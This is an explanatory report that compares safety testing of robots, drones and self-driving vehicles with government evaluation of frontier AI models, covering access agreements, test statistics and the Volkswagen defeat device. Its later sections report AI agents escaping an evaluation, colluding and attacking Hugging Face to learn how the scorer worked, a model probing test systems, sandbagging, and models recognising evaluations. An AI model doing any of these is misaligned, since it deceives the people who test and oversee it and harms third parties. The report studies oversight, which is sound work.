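The first large purchase came before the standards were finished. In 2007 bomb squads in the Washington area held a competition based on an early version of the tests and used the data to decide how to spend $1 million jointly. According to Mobility Engineering's *Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, they chose one type of large robot and one type of small robot so that neighbouring squads could operate each other's equipment.

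The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), the Pentagon body responsible for countering roadside bombs, chose 27 test methods to specify the robots it would buy, which had to be light enough for soldiers to throw into a building. It initially bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan. No law required robot makers to put their robots through the tests, but a company that wanted this contract had little choice.

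NIST built a throwing test for one requirement that had no existing test. An operator threw the robot over a wall 2.4 metres high and then had to drive it around a circle, read hazard labels on a barrel and listen to numbers played inside the barrel. A robot had to survive at least ten throws in a row. Some manufacturers changed their wheels or materials after seeing what broke, and one developed a way for its robot to keep its orientation in flight. Messina and colleagues report that the robots finally delivered were clearly more capable and reliable than those first tested. They helped design the tests, so their opinion is not independent, but the changes to the robots are good evidence that manufacturers took the results seriously.

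By the time Jacoff and colleagues were writing, buyers had used the test methods to specify more than $60 million of purchases for soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams. NIST lets each group of users decide what score is good enough, since a squad that searches aircraft needs different abilities from one that works on open roads. Messina and colleagues advise buyers to look at combinations of abilities that real robots have demonstrated, because a buyer who writes a wish list may ask for a robot that is light, strong and cheap, and end up disappointed or overcharged.

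Manufacturers keep some control over the results. A company can skip a test, or take it and refuse to release the data, and the form is marked "abstained" either way. NIST allows this so that companies will attempt difficult tests without fearing bad publicity. Buyers can protect themselves by counting a missing result as a failure if the ability matters. The agency that sponsors a test event also sees every robot's name in the comparative charts, while each manufacturer sees only the names of its own robots, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*.

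### When a law relies on a standard

Unlike a purchasing condition, which affects only companies that want the contract, a law can affect everyone. Japan's workplace safety rules show how a law can give a standard force without making it the only option. According to a presentation from Japan's occupational safety institute, an industrial robot may work beside people without a fence if its rated output is 80 watts or less. A stronger robot may do so if a risk assessment shows that there is no danger, or if the robot conforms to ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, and has technical documents and a declaration of conformity. A company can rely on its own risk assessment, but many will prefer to follow a standard that the authorities already recognise.

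Under European machinery law, authorities presume that a product meets the legal requirements covered by a standard if it follows that standard and the European Commission has formally cited the standard for this purpose. The maker may prove safety in another way, but this involves more work and uncertainty. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, links the revised European version of ISO 13482 to the EU's machinery legislation, although a draft standard does not carry this presumption.

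The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will extend the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including commercial ones. It was still in the approval stage in June 2026, almost a year after ISO registered the final draft. Companies that design robots for Europe will have to follow this process closely even though the standard is voluntary.

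Public insurance can also make a design feature close to compulsory. In 2016 Japan's health ministry extended long-term care insurance to powered walkers that assist uphill, brake downhill and prevent sudden starts if the user stumbles. The ministry described these functions but did not require ISO certification for eligibility. A company could still sell a walker without these functions, but its customers would not receive the subsidy.

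### Fukushima, the European facilities and China

The Fukushima Robot Test Field in north-eastern Japan is much larger than the Tsukuba centre. The national and prefectural governments spent more than ¥15 billion on it as part of the region's recovery from the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident. It opened fully in 2020, with a mock industrial plant, a tunnel, a bridge, a flooded town and runways. Drone developers and teams that build or train with disaster robots have been important users. In April 2025 the site became part of the Fukushima Institute for Research, Education and Innovation, a national research body.

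Its original purpose is hard to support commercially. According to AIST's 2020 slides, disaster robots were among the kinds that people had expected to become an industry in the 2010s, but they had not reached practical use. Disasters are rare, so few customers need such robots every day. Public ownership makes sense for a site that is valuable partly because it will be available after the next earthquake, but it does not provide a buyer like JIEDDO that orders products when they test well.

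The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities opened in 2023 at sites in several countries, for AI and robotics in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. Their budget is more than €220 million over five years, half from the EU and half from member states and other partners. The users are mainly companies, especially small ones, that want to try a nearly finished product in realistic conditions. For example, a start-up could take a weeding robot to a test farm before selling it to farmers.

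Under the EU AI Act, these facilities can give technical support to companies and to the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems, and they can take part in regulatory sandboxes. Their results can therefore become evidence in a legally required assessment, but the facilities do not approve products themselves.

China is writing standards for humanoid robots while its industry is still growing quickly. State-backed laboratories already test humanoids, and in late 2025 the industry ministry set up a standards committee. Its vice-chairs included the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot, two of the country's best-known manufacturers. In early 2026 the committee published a framework covering components, complete robots, applications and safety. Manufacturers on the committee can explain what is technically possible, but they can also favour designs they already sell.

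### Who gained from writing the standards

In Japan, the project's members were the first to benefit from the standard. They had tested their robots on the equipment that informed it, which helps explain how Panasonic and Daifuku got certificates within weeks. JARI and JQA gained a new line of business. NEDO's reviewers wanted to open the certification scheme to foreign certifiers such as UL and TÜV, which would have given companies more choice and made certificates easier to use abroad.

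Companies outside the project could also download the risk worksheet and hire the centre. But the project's members were mostly large firms, and the reviewers doubted that smaller ones would have the money and staff to use the results. In 2011 reviewers had already warned that a very long risk assessment could make a cheap robot unprofitable. One suggested creating a standard design process and exempting companies that followed it from most of the analysis.

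The manufacturers' involvement improved the tests because the testing group worked with eight kinds of robot that companies intended to sell, and so could find out whether a procedure was practical. But reviewers complained in 2011 that the companies' proposals had determined which robots the project studied, and that robotic arms had received little attention as a result. Three years later the project still had no method for verifying the safety of robots that do manual work.

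In 2014, one reviewer raised a more serious concern that the project had taken good care of people who ride robots but seemed to treat collisions with other people as unavoidable and consider only how much injury was tolerable. Manufacturers would naturally see the problem this way, because their customers are the riders. But the comment is one person's impression and does not prove that companies weakened the standard. The lack of numerical limits does not prove it either, since independent reviewers had also argued against including many detailed criteria.

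The American arrangement gave manufacturers less opportunity to set low standards. They helped write the stair-climbing test procedure, but the bomb squad or the army decided how steep the stairs should be and how many failures it would accept. These buyers also knew that a poor robot could get one of their own people killed. The buyer of a care robot may be a nursing home, while the person the robot might injure is a resident who had no part in the purchase.

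Residents still have little formal role in setting the limits. AIST wrote the numerical criteria for care robots with Shinshu University, JARI, the Japan Robot Association and an association for makers of assistive equipment. Outside experts reviewed the drafts, but none of the five organisations that wrote them represents patients or care workers.

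## How governments gain access to frontier models, and who pays

Robot makers took their machines to public test centres because a certifier or a large buyer wanted the results. The bodies that test frontier models cannot rely on that demand. They choose their own tests and have public money, whereas the FAA never funded the running costs of the American drone test sites. But before release, a model is kept on computers its developer controls, and in Britain and the United States government testers normally get access only if the developer agrees.

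### Two testers funded by taxpayers

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of a government department, so it has no statute of its own defining what it may demand. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only legislation could change this.

The AI Security Institute has large resources for a body with so little authority. Besides its £66 million a year, it reports more than 100 technical staff and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The institute cannot spend that sum, but priority matters when a model is due for release in a fortnight and the tests need thousands of processors. It has attracted skilled staff even though, according to Cavanaugh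 and Camilleri, it pays less than the private sector.

The Biden administration founded CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order in 2023. CAISI receives $10 million a year. ABC News reports that the head of NIST is also the centre's acting director, and that OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support. A company may want this because one competent federal tester could be easier to deal with than several weak ones. NIST's announcements of the centre's testing agreements do not include figures for its staff or computers.

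The size of the budget can affect the findings. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap tests may understate a model's cyber risks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent can keep trying to break into a network for as long as someone pays for the computing. A tester who stops it after an hour may miss an attack that would have succeeded with more time.

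If a thorough attempt at one task cost $1,000 in computing, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $1 million per model. That is a tenth of CAISI's annual allocation but about an eightieth of UK AISI's. The developer might supply the computing free, but the size of the test would then depend on how much the developer was willing to provide. NIST does not state in its announcements who pays for the computing.

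Companies are also starting to contribute to government work on AI risks. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that, under a British plan of 24 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million between them in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. The maximum is about three times UK AISI's annual budget, although "resources" need not mean cash. Tests at the drone sites were a paid service, but this contribution is for the laboratory and does not make the institute's model tests one.

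### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, and would work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

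These memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). If OpenAI had released a model without sharing it first, the institute could have complained publicly or ended the partnership, but it could not have sued.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover research and testing before and after release. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. The emphasis in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* has moved from general safety to national security and the state of international competition in AI. NIST had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. The announcement does not mention the British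 institute.

NIST did not define a "major" model on either occasion, nor did it say how many days before release the government would get one or what would happen if a company refused. The June 2026 executive order suggests up to 30 days, but as part of a voluntary framework.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. This is good evidence that companies give CAISI early access to models, but it does not show how often, because the total also includes models already on sale, which a tester may not need special permission to test.

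### One evaluation from start to finish

The joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model shows how such an agreement works in practice. The American and British institutes both had access to o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. They published a joint report on 18 December, which says that they worked for a limited period with finite resources.

The testers concentrated on cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They ran the same tests on several models that were already public, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A score is hard to interpret without such a comparison, because solving half the problems is worrying only if they are hard or earlier models solved far fewer.

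To test cyberattack skills, the American team used 40 publicly available challenges in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. The new model solved 18 (45%), and the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). The 18 included three cryptography challenges that no other model in the comparison solved.

The British team used 47 challenges, some of them private, and got the opposite ranking. On the challenges it rated as suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%. Both results can be right, because the teams set different problems and each built its own software to let the model run commands and see the results. If only one agency had tested the models, readers would have seen one ranking and had no reason to doubt it, which is a strong argument for giving more than one government access.

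The institutes send their test results to the developer. Neither institute could delay the release of o1, so the feedback could affect it only if OpenAI chose to act, and the published scores cannot show whether it did. The evidence is better for the British institute's work as a whole. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing its parent department's annual report, credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

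The public got the results last, 13 days after OpenAI released o1. This was still fairly prompt for people deciding whether to use the model, but too late for those who thought the results should influence whether OpenAI released it.

### What each level of access reveals

The o1 scores came from giving a model tasks and watching what it did. Testers can learn more if the developer lets them see or change more of the system.

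| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Whether the model is unable to do something or only refuses |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | How hard it is to get past them |
| Visible reasoning | How the model approached a task, as far as it wrote this down | Reasoning that it did not write down |
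| Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples | Whether a little training brings out an ability that ordinary tests missed | How far someone with more time and data could go |
| Weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds | What happens inside the model while it works, on computers the tester controls | How the developer trained it and plans to use it |
| Internal documents | What the developer knew, tested and decided | Whether the documents are complete |

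Suppose testers ask a model to break into 50 simulated computer networks. Through the public interface, it refuses 44 times and succeeds twice. A version without safeguards tries all 50 and gets into 31. The public version's low success rate therefore depends on its safeguards, so the testers need to use that version again to measure how long a determined user would take to get past them.

The model's written reasoning may explain some of the 19 failures. If it describes the network as artificial in three cases, the model may have held back because it recognised a test. The testers could also train the model on a few dozen successful break-ins and run the 50 tasks again. If it then succeeds at 43, the earlier score understated what a criminal with the same examples could achieve. A criminal could train any model this way if its weights were stolen or published.

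NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so its testers have had more access than customers get. UK AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", which suggests that it learns something about how they build their models. Neither body says in these descriptions that it routinely gets model weights or permission to fine-tune.

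Developers have good reason to be careful with weights, because a spy who copies them needs only enough computers to run the model, without the factory that stolen car drawings would require. A government that asked for weights would have to protect them at least as well as the developer does. AI testers could instead work on the developer's machines, much as European vehicle inspectors read sensitive documents at the manufacturer's premises.

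The government also has secrets to protect. If CAISI wants to find out whether a model could help attack a particular military network, its questions may reveal where the network is weak. The developer's employees might be able to read those questions if the test runs on the developer's computers. Classified testing can avoid this by putting the model on government systems, which also reduces the risk that the questions end up in the next model's training data.

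### Late access in 2024 and the dispute over Mythos 5.1

Governments struggled to get early access to models even after companies had agreed to it in principle. Leading developers backed government testing at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not let the British institute test a model before release. A Meta executive objected to satisfying a different tester in every country, and an Anthropic co-founder said that pre-release testing was difficult to put into practice. These were reasonable complaints about a new arrangement, and access did improve. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an unreleased model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI.

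The dispute in 2026 was more serious because a third party intervened. At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited group of American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

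Three weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The US government had already used export controls that summer to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic declined to comment on the request, so it is not clear whether the company would otherwise have shared Mythos 5.1 with the institute.

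Officials said the reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software will find them in American software, and each additional organisation with access is another place it could leak from. These risks justify a short head start but not a long one, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and would have to wait for warnings about its weaknesses.

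A senior official also told Politico that having the United States review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of OpenAI's Astra in early September, the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. OpenAI places Astra in its "critical" category for cybersecurity. American agencies may already have finished reviewing Astra, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

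The administration soon withdrew the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, since the model had already been in use for about five weeks. The Straits Times reports that companies were free to share new models, but does not say that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

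The request also blurred the line between testing models and controlling who else may test them. Sean Cairncross heads the office that asked companies to make the British tester wait, and he was also helping to run CAISI, the American tester. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary had invited him and another White House official to co-manage CAISI about six months before October.

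### Whether a legal right to access would help

Unlike the regulators of drones and driverless shuttles, UK AISI cannot offer permission to operate in return for access. It can offer developers free expert testing, early warning of flaws and credit for cooperating. This has been enough to gain access to many models, but the institute has no remedy when a company, or a company's government, has a stronger reason to refuse.

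The American drone test sites had nearly the opposite problem, because customers came willingly but the FAA had little claim on their results. UK AISI pays for its tests and so has results, but only for the models that developers bring. Public money would have done more to solve the FAA's problem than it does to solve AISI's.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, including through its programming interface or source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate serious risks. The power is most useful once a company offers a model in Europe. It does less to guarantee early access, because the developer can delay the European release.

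A similar British law would strengthen UK AISI against a developer that simply found testing inconvenient. It would have helped less in September, because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies. If the White House had turned its request into an order, they would have had to break either American or British law. The British government could have threatened to keep the models off its market, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there anyway.

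Requiring access by law might also make companies less forthcoming. A developer may lend the institute a model without safeguards partly because the institute is not a regulator. If the law required access, the company's lawyers would work out the least it had to provide. Singapore's experience suggests that this risk is manageable, because companies there have kept providing data to a regulator that can stop their vehicles. A sensible law could require a minimum, such as access to a version with reduced safeguards for a fixed number of days, and leave deeper access to be agreed between the company and the institute.

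Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather reduce the institute's dependence on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, partly by setting requirements for firms that test models for the government. Several other national institutes already use its free evaluation software, Inspect. Such work would make the institute useful even when no developer shared a model, but it would not replace early tests, since a flaw is easiest to fix before millions of people have the product.

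### What the public learns

Outsiders learned little about the private work at the drone sites, and Singapore does not publish the distance a vehicle must cover to pass. In AI testing, the public often does not even know the rules. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised its voluntary testing framework, but it did not release the document or disclose what measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, it had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

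In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its results. There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else design one, and models can learn published questions. Drone sites faced less of either risk, and mostly withheld information to protect their customers' trade secrets.

None of these reasons applies to the terms of access. A government could publish when it received a model, how many days it had to test it, whether the safeguards were on, and which planned tests it did not have time to run. Nobody could build a weapon with that information, and it would reveal few of the developer's secrets. It would also let readers see whether the government had tested the public version for a week or a version without safeguards for a month, which they cannot do for most of CAISI's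 40 or more evaluations.

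## What a passed test shows, for a vehicle and for a model

A tester with full access to a model and plenty of time still has to decide how much a good result proves. Vehicle testers face the same problem and can solve part of it exactly with statistics.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the small delivery van stops for the dummy in all 30 test runs. This result limits how high the van's failure rate can plausibly be, but it does not show that the van never fails. A van that fails one time in 50 would still get through 30 runs without a failure more than half the time.

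If the van fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester finds the value of p at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time, and treats any higher failure rate as implausible. That value is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%. The test is good evidence that the van fails less than one time in eight, but the van could still fail one time in twelve. A rescue robot can pass NIST's stair test with ten clean climbs out of ten, which leaves room for a failure rate of up to 26%.

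With more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths among 300 patients can claim a death rate below about 1%, but not a rate of zero.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

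Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred vehicles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their vehicles safe by test-driving them before sale.

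Ten years later, the American robotaxi operator Waymo has driven almost the calculated distance, with more than 270 million miles covered without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles came from running a passenger service, so most of the evidence arrived after the product was in use. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so the formula for miles without a death does not apply to it directly.

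Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply that its vehicles had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can check them.

Researchers need fewer miles to compare rates of more common kinds of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison after 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. After 56.7 million miles, researchers could compare eleven types of crash separately.

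### Matching the test to the intended use

In the American drone trials, the strength of the safety evidence depends on which flights a regulator counts. Unmanned Airspace gives 48,383 flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in BEYOND's first phase. If none of them had ended in an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate would be about 0.006%, or one in 16,000 flights. But at most 763 of the flights had no observer on the ground. If none of those had ended in an accident, the bound would be about 0.4%, or one in 255. A company that wants to fly without observers can rely only on this second bound, which is more than 60 times higher.

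Both bounds assume that every flight has the same chance of an accident, that one flight's outcome does not affect another's, and that every accident is recorded. They also assume that future flights will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for BEYOND because two participants made nearly all the BVLOS flights. Flying the same quiet route another thousand times would lower the calculated bound without showing how the drone performs over a town.

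In the benchmarks Waymo uses, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. A million miles without an injury crash in Phoenix is therefore weaker evidence about safety in San Francisco than the distance suggests. Overall averages can also hide a vehicle's weak points. Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

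### Four ways to make a vehicle test manageable

Vehicle testers cannot drive every new design for 275 million miles, so they make a smaller claim. The developer states an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, such as certain streets below a certain speed. Analysts note that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says the cities in its data get little or no snow. This gap is minor while the vehicles stay in those cities, but it would be serious if the company used the same record to support a launch in Oslo.

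A model's developer can also state what the model is for, but has much less power to limit it to that use. The model's abilities may even grow after the test without any retraining. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that might call for a new test, including connecting the model to web search, letting customers fine-tune it, and other people discovering better ways to draw out its abilities. The last of these is like a stranger publishing a method that lets the van drive on motorways.

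Track testers also stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. UK AISI similarly works out how a model could contribute to a particular harm and designs tests around that path. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the testers can use prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced people. UK AISI also found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so it could not judge from a low score in one area how much help the model could give in others.

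People who misuse a model choose the situations it faces, whereas a child who steps in front of a van has not studied its sensors to find a blind spot. If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, the upper bound on its rate of compliance is 0.1%, but only for requests from the same mix. An attacker rewords a request until one version works, then uses that version every time and perhaps shares it.

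The effort an attack requires is a better measure of protection against attackers than an average failure rate. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools. In December 2025, a UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

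Simulation lets vehicle testers cover more situations, if they check a sample against real runs, as European approval requires. Automated question sets do a comparable job for models. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone and described a tiered system that would start with a light, automated round lasting one to two weeks, including quality checks. Worrying results would lead to more manual testing by experts. The most thorough tests, which might include studies with human participants, could take several weeks. The institute did not know how reliably the quick tests predicted the results of the slow ones.

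Model testers also cannot check their tests against reality for the gravest risks. A track team can drive a real van at a dummy, but nobody can responsibly check a biology test by letting someone use the model to make a pathogen. The institute has to use safer substitute tasks and ask experts whether those tasks are close enough to the real thing.

Vehicle regulators also monitor vehicles after launch. American operators of self-driving vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA, including many that are too minor for a police report. A crash leaves a vehicle at the scene, so investigators know whose product was involved. But the victim of a fraudulent email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. A developer can monitor use of its own service, but it cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

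### When a model passes by failing

An autonomous van passes a braking test by stopping, but in a test for dangerous abilities, the reassuring result is that the AI model fails at the task. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, while 30 failed attempts may only mean that the testers tested it badly.

Even if the testers did everything well, 30 failures are still compatible with a success rate of 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, a criminal who tried 50 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The same rate would be alarming for failures in a van, where each one could kill someone, and it is alarming for successes in a hacking model because the attacker may need only one and can often ignore the failed attempts.

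UK AISI conceded in *Early lessons* that it had a long way to go in drawing out hidden abilities before it could claim to match what a determined user might achieve. Testers can also overstate an ability if they refine their methods on the tasks they use for the final score, so the institute refines its methods on separate tasks.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the institute's December 2025 report, says models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. There was no evidence at that point of models doing it spontaneously.

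### Volkswagen's cars and the laboratory test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States, from the 2009 to the 2015 model years, that behaved differently during the official emissions test. In that test, a car's wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory while the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software, which regulators call a defeat device, recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully only when it detected the test. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

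Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with portable equipment that measured their emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, had hired them to test the cars. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, although both met it in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, from a different maker, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment was unlikely to be at fault.

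Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The university's researchers needed the same measurement in two settings, one that the car's software could detect as a test and one that it could not, but they did not need to know that the software existed. The laboratory test was easy to detect because it was so consistent, and that consistency also made its results comparable between cars.

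The European Union had begun preparing an on-road emissions test before the scandal, and made it part of type approval for new models in September 2017. Testers drive the car in traffic through towns, on country roads and on motorways, with portable equipment attached. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides during the drive, and the EU later reduced this allowance. Traffic, hills and weather vary between drives, which makes the results less precise but also makes it harder for a manufacturer to write software that recognises the test. The EU kept the laboratory test as well.

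### Models that recognise an evaluation

AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts in *EvalDetectBench*, a study with two co-authors from UK AISI. Of these transcripts, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use, including conversations with the public and coding sessions. The researchers asked each model which kind each transcript was, and chose the questions that worked best for that model.

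Given one transcript of an evaluation and one of a real conversation, the models would pick out the evaluation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. The real conversations came from public sources, so they may not closely resemble those a developer sees on its own service.

Li and colleagues used questions to measure models' ability to recognise a test. A model that can answer the question when asked may never consider it while working, or may consider it and behave no differently. However, the study cites evidence from other experiments that recognition matters. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, lists models that recognise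 tests and adjust their behaviour among the pressures on human oversight that are already visible.

Such signals seem to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. The clues that reveal a test may depend on the model's size. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), small models react strongly to a few words, while models approaching 12 billion parameters, still small by frontier standards, reason more about why someone might be asking. Changing a test's layout may therefore fool a small model but still leave a larger one with many clues.

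Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, but a model can learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. The cars always looked cleaner in the laboratory than they were, but a model that recognises a test may behave either better, because it treats the test as a check on its behaviour, or worse, because it treats the test as a simulation in which nothing can cause real harm. A tester who suspects that a model has recognised the test therefore cannot assume that it behaves worse in real use.

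The closest equivalent to the on-road test is a test made from real conversations. In a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, testers remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write another. This gives the model a realistic setting, but the earlier replies still come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that produced the conversation affected the judgments even after they replaced its last nine messages.

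Governments would also have trouble getting the conversations, because these belong to the commercial model's developer and contain customers' private business, whereas anyone can obtain a Volkswagen and test it on a drive to Seattle. A tester with access to the model's internals could instead try to suppress the signal associated with recognising tests and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

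### Keeping the test contained

Closed tracks and reserved airspace work because testers know roughly what they are containing. An engineer can use a van's mass and top speed to calculate how strong the barrier must be. The van is not trying to escape, and if it does get through, people can see it and it has to stop when its battery runs out.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The research group METR sent two staff members and a colleague from another organisation to investigate at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's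 automatic scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

The vehicle precedents offer limited help here. In a hacking evaluation, a model tries to break into computer systems, and the barrier around it is also made of computer systems. A more capable model needs a stronger barrier, but the testers do not know how capable the model is until they have run the test. Track engineers do not have this problem, because they know a van's top speed before they test it.

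The timing of the danger also differs. The main danger to the public from vehicles begins when they leave the test track, so requiring a permit at that point protects people. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it, and the harm happened during a test.

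UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that tried to reach the institute's test systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The testers had accidentally given the model an impossible task. Impossible tasks also played a part in the July attack, where METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one. Checking that each task can be solved may therefore be a safety measure as well as good scientific practice.

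The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers. These records would resemble the crash reports that robotaxi operators file, but without a legal duty, they would depend on companies' willingness to report their own failures.

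### Fast-changing models and cheap repetition

Old test results lose value faster for models than for most vehicles. A developer may release a new version within months, and it may not have the same weaknesses as the last one. Robotaxis have a milder form of this problem. Waymo is on the sixth generation of its driving system, so earlier generations drove some of its 270 million miles.

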